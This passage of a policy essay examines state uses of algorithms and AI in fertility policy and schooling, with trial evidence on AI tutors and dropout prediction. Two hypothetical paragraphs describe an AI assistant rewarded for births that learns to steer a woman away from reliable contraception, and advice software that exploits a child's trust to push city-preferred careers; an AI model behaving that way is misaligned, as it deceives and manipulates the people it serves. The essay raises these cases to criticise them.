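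A controlled trial could give better evidence. The city could choose at random which applicants join immediately and which wait two years, then compare the two groups' marriage rates. It would have to count everyone assigned to each group, including people who never finished registering, because those who do finish are probably more eager to marry.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

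n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who marry without and with the app, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance. If 5 per cent would marry without the app and the app raises this to 8 per cent, each group needs about 1,060 people. If the app raises it only to 6 per cent, each group needs about 8,200. Tokyo has had enough applicants for either trial.

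People on the app might marry members who would otherwise have married someone on the waiting list. The app would then seem to work, because its users would marry more often than people on the waiting list, even if the total number of marriages hadn't changed. Opening the app in some districts before others would reduce this problem. To learn about births, researchers would have to follow both groups for perhaps ten years. They should also ask whether people had as many children as they wanted and were happy in their marriages.

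### One match at a time in Singapore

Singapore's government began matchmaking earlier, in 1984, when it set up the Social Development Unit to encourage graduates to marry. One user recalled in The Star's *Pushing for babies* (2006) that as she approached 30, her counsellor urged her to hurry because her chances of finding a husband would soon fade. The government later merged the unit with its service for non-graduates and confirmed in 2025 that the combined service had closed.

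On 29 September 2026 the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) began testing a matchmaking service, FirstDate, on unmarried public officers aged 21 to 35. It raised the age limit to 45 for the second round, as The Straits Times' *FirstDate dating pilot by GovTech raises age limit to 45* reports. Participants log in with their national digital identity and answer 33 questions on topics including hobbies, religion and how they handle disagreements. They receive at most one match per round, with a compatibility score and a personal note but no photograph. Both people have three days to accept, and the service shares their contact details only if both do.

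FirstDate began as a staff project at a hackathon. GovTech said in The Straits Times' *FirstDate will not match public officers with colleagues from same agency* that the team wanted to know whether people would consider each introduction more carefully if they received fewer. That is a more modest aim than raising the birth rate, and a short pilot can test it.

The service uses an algorithm that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It finds a stable matching, in which no two people both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Suppose three men and three women have these preferences.

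| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | Mei | Priya | Sara |
| Ben | Priya | Mei | Sara |
| Dan | Mei | Priya | Sara |
| Mei | Ben | Arun | Dan |
| Priya | Arun | Ben | Dan |
| Sara | Arun | Ben | Dan |

If the men propose, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Each man proposes to his first choice. Arun and Dan propose to Mei, who provisionally accepts Arun and rejects Dan. Ben proposes to Priya, who provisionally accepts him.
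2. Dan proposes to Priya, his second choice. She prefers Ben, so she rejects Dan.
3. Dan proposes to Sara, who has no other offer and accepts. Everyone now has a partner, so the provisional matches become final.

Arun is with Mei, Ben with Priya and Dan with Sara. Mei would rather be with Ben, but Ben is already with his first choice. Dan and Sara ranked each other last, but the matching is stable because nobody they prefer would leave a partner for them.

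If the women propose instead, Mei gets Ben and Priya gets Arun, which gives both women their first choice and both men their second. In general, everyone on the proposing side does at least as well as they could in any stable matching, so a designer who chooses which side proposes also chooses which side to favour.

FirstDate's participants never rank one another. The software infers their rankings from the questionnaire, so the matching is stable only if the inferred rankings are correct. Kenneth Tan, a psychologist at Singapore Management University, told The Straits Times that such services can at most screen out obvious mismatches and make it easier for plausible partners to meet. Good evidence supports him. For *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel collected more than 100 measures of people's traits and preferences before a series of speed dates. Machine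 learning could partly predict who would be popular and who would be keen on others in general, but it couldn't predict which people would be especially attracted to each other.

Another Singaporean service, the Aphrodite Project, uses the same algorithm for university students and alumni. It says it has matched more than 107,000 people. About two in five met the person they were matched with, and the service has recorded 14 engagements and marriages. Many of its users are too young to be thinking of marriage, and some couples may not have reported theirs, but clearly only a small share of matches lead to marriage.

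Singaporeans seem fairly relaxed about the state's involvement. CNA's *About a third of Singaporean singles likely to use GovTech dating platform* reports on a YouGov survey in which 44 per cent supported government-backed matchmaking and only 8 per cent opposed it. A woman who went on a date through FirstDate was less comfortable at first. In The Business Times' *The government played Cupid. Did sparks fly?*, she says it felt "really dystopian" for the government to offer her S$30 in vouchers to go out with a man it had picked.

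The questionnaire also asks whether people see themselves having children, and "definitely not" is one of the answers, according to the full list in *How Singapore's government-run dating service works* (Kai, 2026). A matchmaker can use that answer to introduce people who agree about children, but a government that cared only about births could use it to put applicants who don't want children at the back of the queue. Those applicants would have difficulty finding out that this had happened.

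Iran's state-approved app, Hamdam, supervises couples much more closely. An institute belonging to the state's Islamic Propagation Organization launched it in 2021. AFP reported at the time that users take a psychological test, and that consultants are present when the app introduces the two families and stay in contact with the couple for four years after the wedding. The head of Iran's cyberspace police said it was the only legal platform of its kind, whereas people who dislike Tokyo's app can use a private one.

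### Predicting pregnancies

Officials in the Argentine province of Salta tried to predict teenage pregnancies so they could prevent them. In 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that a system built with Microsoft could identify, five or six years in advance and by name and address, girls who were "86 per cent" predestined to become pregnant as teenagers. The data came from surveys of poor districts and included each girl's age, ethnicity and disability, and whether her home had hot water.

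Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory examined the published method and found three serious mistakes, including one in the test of accuracy. Because pregnancies were rare in the data, the developers had generated extra records that closely resembled the real ones. They did this before dividing the records into a training set and a test set, so a girl's record could end up in the first and a near-copy of it in the second. A program that had merely memorised her record would get the near-copy right, but it might be useless for a girl whose record was not in the data.

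The records were also unreliable, because families may hide a teenager's pregnancy from a government interviewer, especially if she had an abortion, which was then illegal in most cases. The survey described girls' circumstances at the time of the interview, when some were already pregnant or had given birth. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the developers needed data on how girls were living five years before they became pregnant. With the data they had, the model could at best identify the circumstances of girls who had already been pregnant.

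Even an accurate list of names would not have shown officials how to help. They might have offered contraception or better schooling, but they could have offered either to every girl in the district without ranking anyone. Jemio, Hagerty and Aranda investigated the system for Wired in 2022 and found no official review of its effects on the girls.

The Dutch study discussed earlier, which came from a contest called PreFer, found births hard to predict even with better data. Sivak, Stulp and colleagues gave teams information on people in the Netherlands up to 2020, and the teams tried to predict which of those aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey that asks the same people about their families, work and opinions every year, and others used government registers covering the whole population. The organisers held back the outcomes, which avoided the flaw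 that inflated Salta's results.

A government with a birth target would need to know whose decision to have a child depends on its policies, which the contest didn't measure. Other people will have a child, or won't, whatever the government does. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 women will have a child next year without help, and another 20 would if they had childcare. A perfect forecast of births would identify only the 100. To find the 20, the government would have to compare similar women with and without childcare, or ask women what is stopping them.

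### What payments for births achieve

In 2007, Spain introduced a €2,500 payment for each birth, which it abolished at the end of 2010. In *Cash Transfers and Fertility* (2023), González and Trommlerová estimated that births rose by 3 per cent after the payment began, partly because fewer women had abortions, and fell by 6 per cent after it ended.

With a 3 per cent increase, the government makes 103 payments for every three additional births, so each additional birth costs 103 × €2,500 ÷ 3, or about €86,000. This is very expensive if the only aim is to raise births, but the other 100 payments are still useful if the government also wants to help families with a new baby.

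Larger payments can raise births more. Between 1988 and 1997, Quebec paid families up to C$8,000 for a birth, with the largest payments for third and later children. Kevin Milligan estimated in *Quebec's Baby Bonus* (2002) that births rose by about 12 per cent among eligible families and 25 per cent among those eligible for the full amount.

Early results can exaggerate the lasting effect of a birth incentive, because some couples have a planned child sooner. Suppose a town has 1,000 births a year, and a temporary bonus leads 100 couples to have a baby this year instead of next. Births rise to 1,100 and then fall to 900. Officials who looked only at the first year would report a 10 per cent increase, although no couple had an extra child. Hungary's fertility rate rose from about 1.25 children per woman in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021, while its government spent heavily on families. By 2024 it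 had fallen below 1.4. Earlier timing and the economy may each explain part of both changes.

Public childcare also has a good record of raising births. In *Children of a (Policy) Revolution* (2016), Bauernschuster, Hener and Rainer estimated that adding public childcare places for another 10 per cent of small children in western Germany raised births by about 2.8 per cent. Doepke and Kindermann suggest a reason in *Bargaining over Babies* (2019). They found that in countries with very low fertility, women are more likely than their partners to oppose having another child, particularly where men do little of the childcare. In their model, a policy that reduces the childcare that falls to mothers can raise births more than twice as much as a general subsidy that costs the same.

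None of these policies has brought a country with very low fertility back to replacement level. Payments and childcare lead to some additional births, mostly among couples who were already close to having a child.

China is now trying several of them at once. It pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, or 10,800 yuan over three years, and has made the last year of preschool free. The YuWa Population Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, has estimated that raising a child to 18 costs about 538,000 yuan, so the payments cover about 2 per cent of that. On the evidence from Spain and Quebec, the payments are unlikely to have a large effect.

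Other Chinese measures do more to pressure people who don't want a child. In January 2026 the government began charging 13 per cent value-added tax on condoms and other contraceptives, which had been exempt for three decades, while exempting childcare and matchmaking services. The small price rise won't persuade anyone to become a parent, though it might cause a few unintended pregnancies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that local officials were visiting or phoning women to ask whether they planned to have children. Women who remember how such officials enforced the one-child limit have good reason to find these questions threatening, even if the official only wants to offer a subsidy.

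### Choosing parents and embryos

Some governments have cared about who has children as well as how many are born. In 1983 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained that educated women were having too few children and uneducated women too many. He believed that ability was about 80 per cent inherited. The next year his government gave children priority in school admissions if their mother was a graduate with at least three children. It also offered S$10,000 to poor women with little schooling if they agreed to be sterilised after one or two children.

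Both offers were voluntary, but S$10,000 was a great deal of money to poor women, and the government was paying them not to have children because it thought their children would be less valuable to the country. The scheme also angered many graduates. The governing party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 points in the 1984 election, and the government dropped the school priority in 1985.

American companies such as Orchid and Nucleus sell embryo selection to individual parents. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos. The company reads each embryo's DNA, adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and scores the embryo's risk of various diseases. Some companies also score it for height or intelligence. This does not change the embryo's genes, unlike the gene editing that, according to Qazinform, Japan has passed a bill to prevent.

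The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is approximately

gain = σ × √(r² / 2) × k

σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and r² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The formula halves r² because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. k is how far the best of several embryos is likely to be above their average, which is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

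If a score predicts 5 per cent of the differences in IQ, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos gives an expected gain of about 2.8 points. Choosing from ten raises the gain to about 3.7. Karavani and colleagues estimated a similar gain of about 2.5 points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They also checked height scores in large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

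Scores have improved since then. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect was telling couples they could gain more than six IQ points by choosing among ten embryos. By the formula above, its score would have to predict about 14 per cent of the differences in IQ for a gain that large. Even then, the gain would be an average, and a particular couple's chosen embryo could easily turn out to have a lower IQ than one they rejected. Scores also tend to be less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the genetic data come from Europeans.

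Private embryo scoring lacks the worst feature of Singapore's scheme because no official decides which women should have children. The state could still bring that feature back by paying for IVF only if parents chose a high-scoring embryo. IVF also puts a physical burden on the woman but not her partner, since she has to take hormones and have an operation to collect her eggs. Couples who need IVF already accept this, but a fertile woman would take it on for an expected gain of three IQ points in her child.

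### The number of children people want

At a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, 179 governments agreed on a standard for population policy. Their programme of action, which isn't legally binding, recognises the right of all couples and individuals to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when, and to have the information and means to do so. It allows governments to have demographic goals, but says they should not impose these on family planning services as targets or quotas. It also notes that most schemes to raise or lower fertility with incentives have had little effect.

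The Cairo standard allows some policies that raise births, but a government can't identify them by counting births alone. Suppose that in a group of 100 women, 20 will have one child fewer than they want and 10 will have one more. If childcare helps 10 of the first group to have the child they want, births rise by 10 and the number of women who have more or fewer children than they want falls from 30 to 20. If instead the government makes contraception hard to get and 10 of the other 70 women have a child they didn't want, births also rise by 10, but that number rises from 30 to 40.

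A government can show that it is helping people have the children they want by funding both contraception and fertility treatment, and by publishing how many people have fewer children than they want, how many have more, and by how much. Wishes can change under pressure, so the survey should be anonymous and run by an independent body.

The costs are also unevenly shared. Kleven, Landais and Søgaard found in *Children and Gender Inequality* (2019) that having children created a long-run earnings gap of about 20 per cent between Danish women and men, even though Danish women have much better access to childcare than most. A single payment of €2,500 would make up for very little of such a loss. If taxpayers gain from other people's children, they have a reason to pay more of the cost. Fathers can also do more of the work at home. Advice to hurry, like the Singaporean counsellor's, leaves the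 costs with the woman and adds to the pressure on her. Accurate information about age and fertility can still be useful to her, as long as she also hears about the costs.

An AI system could break the Cairo rule against quotas without any official setting one. Suppose the city with falling births trains its assistant by rewarding conversations that led to a birth. The assistant could learn to steer the 29-year-old resident towards a less reliable method or another subject whenever she asks about contraception, as a clinic worker with a quota might. The city could avoid this by judging the assistant on whether women later said it answered their questions accurately and helped them carry out their own decisions.

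## Directing the education of children

A six-year-old whom nobody teaches won't learn to read, and at twenty she will have far fewer choices than her peers. Asking for her consent settles little, because she can't yet judge what she would be giving up. People who object to paternalism towards adults, on the grounds that adults can run their own lives, therefore can't simply extend the objection to schools. They have to say who should direct a child, and towards what.

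### Parents, the state and the future adult

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential answer in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults have some rights that children can't use yet, such as the right to choose an occupation. Feinberg thought that parents and the state must protect these rights until the child grows up, and that either can violate them years in advance. A six-year-old girl can't choose an occupation yet, but if her parents never let her learn to read, they will have made most of that choice for her by the time she can.

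Feinberg discussed a Wisconsin case in which Amish parents refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade because they feared that high school would draw the children away from their faith and from farming. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1972. Feinberg had some sympathy with them, but he thought that an education which fits a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others.

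The philosopher Claudia Mills objects that nobody can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day is not becoming a gymnast, and one who tries a new instrument every month will never play any of them well. Mills is right, but her objection applies only if Feinberg is asking for as many options as possible. On a more modest reading, he is asking that a child reach adulthood able to judge the life her parents chose for her, and to leave it.

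The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) divides authority over schooling between the state and parents but does not fully settle whose authority prevails. Article 26 makes elementary education compulsory, which gives the state a claim, but it also gives parents "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children receive. It sets the full development of the human personality as an aim of education, which limits both the state and parents.

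Mill wanted the state to require education but not to supply most of it. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". Parents would choose the school, and children would take public examinations to show that they had learned to read. A father whose child failed might be fined. On disputed subjects such as religion, examiners would ask what various people believed, not which beliefs were true.

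An AI tutor can adapt its pace and examples to each child and still give every child in the country the same account of why a war began, so this adaptation does not by itself remove Mill's worry about uniformity. State schools were never that uniform, because thousands of teachers interpreted the curriculum in their own ways.

Schools use software to teach pupils, sort them and steer them towards courses or careers. Good evidence about one of these uses is of little help in assessing the others, since a program that explains fractions well may still be bad at identifying who should study engineering.

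### What pupils can do without the tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how pupils do once they lose access to an AI tutor. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes at a large high school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's material. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

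The researchers varied only the practice period, assigning each class to one of three conditions. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with added instructions for each problem. These included the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected, and directed the model to offer hints without giving away the answer.

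Adding the estimated effects to the average marks of the pupils without AI gives these results, out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The chatbot GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems it often got wrong with those it seldom did. Its logical errors sharply lowered practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but mistakes were the smaller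 problem, and more accurate answers might tempt pupils to rely on a chatbot even more.

Pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although its safeguards had only removed the harm and hadn't produced a gain. This gives adults a reason to decide how children use such tools. But adults can misjudge them too, since a school that relied on practice marks and pupils' opinions would have called both versions a success.

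### Trials that found gains

A trial in Benin City, Nigeria, did find one. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme for the World Bank in nine public schools. About half of the eligible pupils, typically aged 15, volunteered, and a lottery decided who took part. For six weeks the winners could attend two 90-minute sessions a week, working in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, a free chatbot running GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked round to keep the pairs on task.

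The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a pencil-and-paper test at the end, enough to put the average winner ahead of about 62 per cent of the other volunteers. The test covered English, computers and AI, and the gain on English alone was 0.24. The gain on the school's own exam, which covered the whole year's English, was 0.21.

The pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, while the winners got up to 18 hours of English with a teacher in the room. The trial therefore shows that the programme as a whole worked, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the teacher and the extra lesson time. Only 422 of the 657 winners and 337 of the 671 losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues made several corrections for this and still found a gain, though leaving out one large school cut the main estimate by half. They equate the result with one and a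 half to two years of ordinary schooling, but that figure depends as much on how little pupils learn in an ordinary year as on the tutoring. Pupils who already had good marks and those from better-off homes gained the most.

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, and none on pupils in American schools. In those papers, people made clear gains while they had access to AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. In the November update, Stanford SCALE (2026) counted 52 papers, including five new studies of pupils in American schools, but still called the evidence sparse.

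In a recent trial, English pupils revising for science exams either used an AI tutor called Medly or revised as usual. According to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on a later test and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second, and more of those revising as usual dropped out. The true gain is larger than the estimate if the keenest pupils in that group were more likely to stay, and smaller if they left because they thought the second test was a waste of time.

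In another trial, 770 students in Taipei learned Python programming with an AI tutor for five months. Some got problems in a fixed order, and the rest got problems that software picked to match their progress. Wharton AI & Analytics' *Why Better AI Tutors Aren’t About Better Answers* reports that the personalized sequence raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly six to nine months of learning. The tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion to months was "not a perfect estimate". Since both groups had the chatbot, the trial didn't test whether having one helped. It does suggest that software may be better than a fixed syllabus at choosing exercises, a task few pupils would mind giving up.

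### Using AI to learn and using it to finish

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for an ordinary chatbot without safeguards than the Turkish study did. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students were allowed to use AI in half of the sessions. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

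The students' chat records may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. About 61 per cent of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations. Only 9 per cent had it do the work for them, and their essays were no longer better than average when they had to write without it a week later. Since students chose how to use the chatbot, those who delegated may already have been less interested. The students were also undergraduates at a selective college, who may be less tempted than 15-year-olds to ask a chatbot for the answer.

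Everyone in that experiment studied for about the same time, but a pupil at home can stop as soon as the work is done. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared maths problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised with unsupervised work, and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent and the knowledge they gained. The study did not assign students to use AI, so other changes might explain part of this. The paper has also not been peer reviewed, as FutureEd's *From the Field* notes.

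Many pupils don't use educational software enough for its quality to matter. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of pupils use such tools as their makers recommend. Use of Goblins, a maths tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona, was higher by one measure. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, though only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week. The pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been more motivated.

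The same researcher, Jing Liu, also ran a randomised trial at the University of Maryland, where 15 of 30 professors added an AI assistant to their courses. Barshay reports that the assistant made students less engaged and lowered their grades. In Arizona, by contrast, teachers chose which problems to set and could add their own. The two studies differed in students' ages, subjects and tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the teacher's role. Still, teachers or safeguards also limited what the software did in Nigeria and in the half of the Turkish experiment where it did no harm.

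### Sorting pupils by risk

Teaching software that misjudges a pupil can correct the error at the next exercise, but software that sorts pupils may have no later chance to do so. Suppose a school district has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out. A warning system that identifies 70 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the other 900 will flag 70 + 135 = 205 pupils. Only 70 of the 205, or 34 per cent, will drop out, and the system will miss 30 others who do.

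The system has classified 835 of 1,000 pupils correctly, but it would have classified 900 correctly by flagging nobody. Whether its 135 false alarms do any harm depends on what happens to the pupils it flags. Offering them unnecessary tutoring wastes some money, while moving them out of the classes that lead to university could deprive them of a career.

From 2012, Wisconsin's education department used software to predict which middle-school pupils would finish high school on time, based on more than 40 facts about each pupil, including race, family income and test scores. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the software ranked pupils fairly accurately. Nearly 97 per cent of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, but so did 70 per cent of those it rated high-risk.

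To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for high risk, who were nearly alike except for the label. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. Predicting which pupils were at risk may have been easier than helping them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what schools should do about a high score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

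Trials elsewhere have been only slightly more encouraging. In 2014 the US government randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had not changed suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that, in the same trial, the system also reduced the number of failed courses.

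Wisconsin might not have needed a score for each child. Its school districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as facts about the pupil. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools. Perdomo and colleagues calculated that helping pupils in the worst-placed schools would do at least as much for graduation rates as choosing pupils by individual score. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be a "much more actionable" approach. It would also avoid labelling individual pupils. But it would do little for a girl in a prosperous school whose father had just died, so a teacher would have to notice her. The researchers warn against applying the result to places such as New York City without further work.

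### England's exam grades in 2020

England used an algorithm to decide pupils' grades in 2020, when the covid-19 pandemic stopped them from sitting exams. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be too generous, so for most classes it used only the ranking. It gave out grades in rank order to match the results of earlier pupils at the same school, adjusted for how the 2020 pupils had done in previous exams.

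A school's best physicist in years could miss an A because no one there had recently got one. Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than teachers had estimated. Very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' estimates. After several days of protest, the government gave pupils their teacher's estimate wherever it was higher.

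Ofqual was right that teachers' grades were generous. The share of top grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent when they were used, which devalued those grades. But an exam gives a pupil a chance to prove a forecast about her wrong, and the algorithm removed that chance. It might have kept the national totals right and still treated thousands of pupils unfairly.

### Whether a forecast narrows a child's path

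Wisconsin's dropout forecast was only advisory, but a forecast can come true because people believe it. Schools saw a green, yellow or red label beside each student's name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Kennise Perry, who thought her own schools had probably considered her high-risk, said of children labeled that way, "you're not even giving them a chance". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, partly because the idea of "the dropout" carries a stigma with a racial history.

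Psychologists have tested how much teachers' expectations affect pupils' results. In the 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that certain pupils were about to make unusual progress. They had picked the names at random, but in the youngest classes the chosen pupils gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the later research in 2005 and concluded that such effects exist but are usually small, though they may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

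The Wisconsin comparison fits that conclusion. If red labels had ruined many children's prospects, pupils just above the cut-off should have graduated noticeably less often than pupils just below it. A drop of more than 2 points in the graduation rate is unlikely, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect on pupils far above the cut-off, and it could miss harm to a group too small to change the average.

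Nobody can tell from a system's accuracy whether it is doing this kind of harm. In the district with 205 flagged pupils, for example, help might keep 14 of the 70 likely dropouts in school in one case, while in another the label might discourage 14 of the 135 who would have been fine.

| After the warning | Flagged pupils who drop out | Warnings that come true | Dropouts in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
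| Nothing changes | 70 of 205 | 34% | 100 |
| Help works | 56 of 205 | 27% | 86 |
| The label discourages pupils | 84 of 205 | 41% | 114 |

An official who judged the system by how often its warnings came true would prefer the harmful version. To avoid this mistake, a district has to compare similar pupils with and without the warning, as Perdomo and colleagues did, and record what help each pupil got.

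The Wisconsin findings also complicate the complaint that software limits a child's future. On the day a child enrols there, before anyone has scored her, her school and district largely predict whether she will graduate. Deleting the score wouldn't change her prospects much, but giving her school better teachers might. If state officials did that because a forecast embarrassed them, the forecast would have given her more opportunities.

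### Steering towards courses and careers

The risk of narrowing is greatest when software recommends what a pupil should study, because then it influences what she tries. Suppose the resident of the city with falling births now has a daughter of 14 who must choose between a physics course, which could lead to engineering, and a technician's course. Let an engineering career be worth 100 to her and a technician's 60. She has a 60 per cent chance of passing physics. If she fails, she can take the technician's course a year late, which lowers its value to 50. She is certain to pass that course if she starts it now. Choosing physics is worth

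0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80

on average, against 60 for the safe course. Yet a system that earns its score from pass rates will recommend the safe course, and its forecast will look excellent. The girl will pass, and nobody will find out whether she could have passed physics.

The 60 per cent may be misleading too. If few girls from her school took physics because teachers discouraged them, the estimate will reflect that discouragement. There is also reason for caution in the contest on predicting teenagers' lives, described earlier, where the best entries explained only about a fifth of the differences in grades. The adviser could show her the odds, what would improve them and how hard it is to switch later, then let her choose. That would respect Feinberg's right better than a ranking, and it would tell her what each choice rules out, which a 14-year-old is most likely to overlook.

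The city also has its own interests. If it expects a shortage of nurses, it may want the software to recommend nursing more often. Paying nurses more would openly reward people for meeting a public need. If the software responded to the shortage by telling a child that nursing suits her, it would use her trust in its advice to serve the city's aims for its population, and she is much less able than her mother to suspect this.

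### National programmes

The British government plans to offer schools in England AI tutoring tools, which it says could benefit 450,000 pupils aged about 13 to 16 who get free school meals. In January 2026 the Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* promised that schools would have the tools by the end of 2027. Teachers and companies are to develop them together and fit them to the National Curriculum, so the state sets the aims. The department cited evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months, but those studies were of adults teaching children, as Chantler-Hicks (2026) points out in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*. Becky Francis, who heads the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity behind the research, said that evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

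The evidence for AI tutoring depends a good deal on who supervises the machine. In a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15, human tutors checked each message that Google's LearnLM drafted and edited it where necessary. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports that pupils then solved 66.2 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no editing. A later study, described in Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), found that human teachers were more effective and that one AI tool gave poor feedback. Chantler-Hicks notes that the government has not made clear how large a role human tutors will have in its tutoring scheme.

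Who controls the AI used in schools differs between countries. In December 2025 El Salvador's government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that they would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million public school pupils over two years. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on the social network X after an update by xAI. A country that relies on one company's model for its lessons has to worry that any update could cause a similar failure. A foreign company might even be able to mould a country's children alike by accident, a danger Mill didn't imagine when he warned against governments doing so.

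Estonia's AI Leap began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in upper secondary school. The state and private companies run it together, and it gives pupils access to AI and trains teachers. Its pupils are mostly 16 or older, so they can object for themselves as a seven-year-old can't. China puts more emphasis on teaching children about AI. Beijing has required its schools to give at least eight hours of such lessons a year since September 2025. Under national guidance from that year, primary pupils shouldn't use open-ended text generators on their own. The Chinese state sets the aims, and families can't easily decline the lessons because they are part of ordinary schooling.

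Families could easily refuse the Nigerian trial because it took place after school, pupils had to volunteer, and guardians signed consent forms. Once an AI tutor becomes part of the school day, a family that refuses it needs a comparable lesson from someone else. A rich family in England can hire a human tutor, but a family on free school meals may find that its only alternative is no tutor at all. Its consent is then weak evidence that it approves of the AI tutor.

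Feinberg's argument also limits what parents may refuse. Some parents will object to a tutor because it records their child's mistakes or belongs to a company they distrust, and others because it teaches evolution. Mill's scheme of public examinations suggests a way to treat the two groups differently. Families could choose another tutor, or a teacher with a textbook, as long as the child still learned what she would need to disagree with them later. More of the choice would pass to her as she grew older. On Feinberg's view, her opinion should count for a good deal by 16, when she might want a tutor her parents had refused or want to drop one they had chosen.

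## Whether people can consent to being managed

A seven-year-old can't agree to an AI tutor, but an adult can. An adult's agreement matters because, by Dworkin's definition, steering someone who has consented to being steered isn't paternalism. Defenders of benevolent machines can therefore argue that the machines would manage only people who agreed. Critics reply that much of what passes for agreement is only silence, or a guess about what someone would say.

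Suppose a city with falling births offers a 29-year-old resident a free AI planner for health, study and family life. It sets her meals and check-ups, picks her evening courses, and decides when she and her partner should try for a child. The city could claim five kinds of consent to this arrangement.

| Kind of consent | What happened | The most it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | She read what the planner does and signed up | What she agreed to, until she withdraws |
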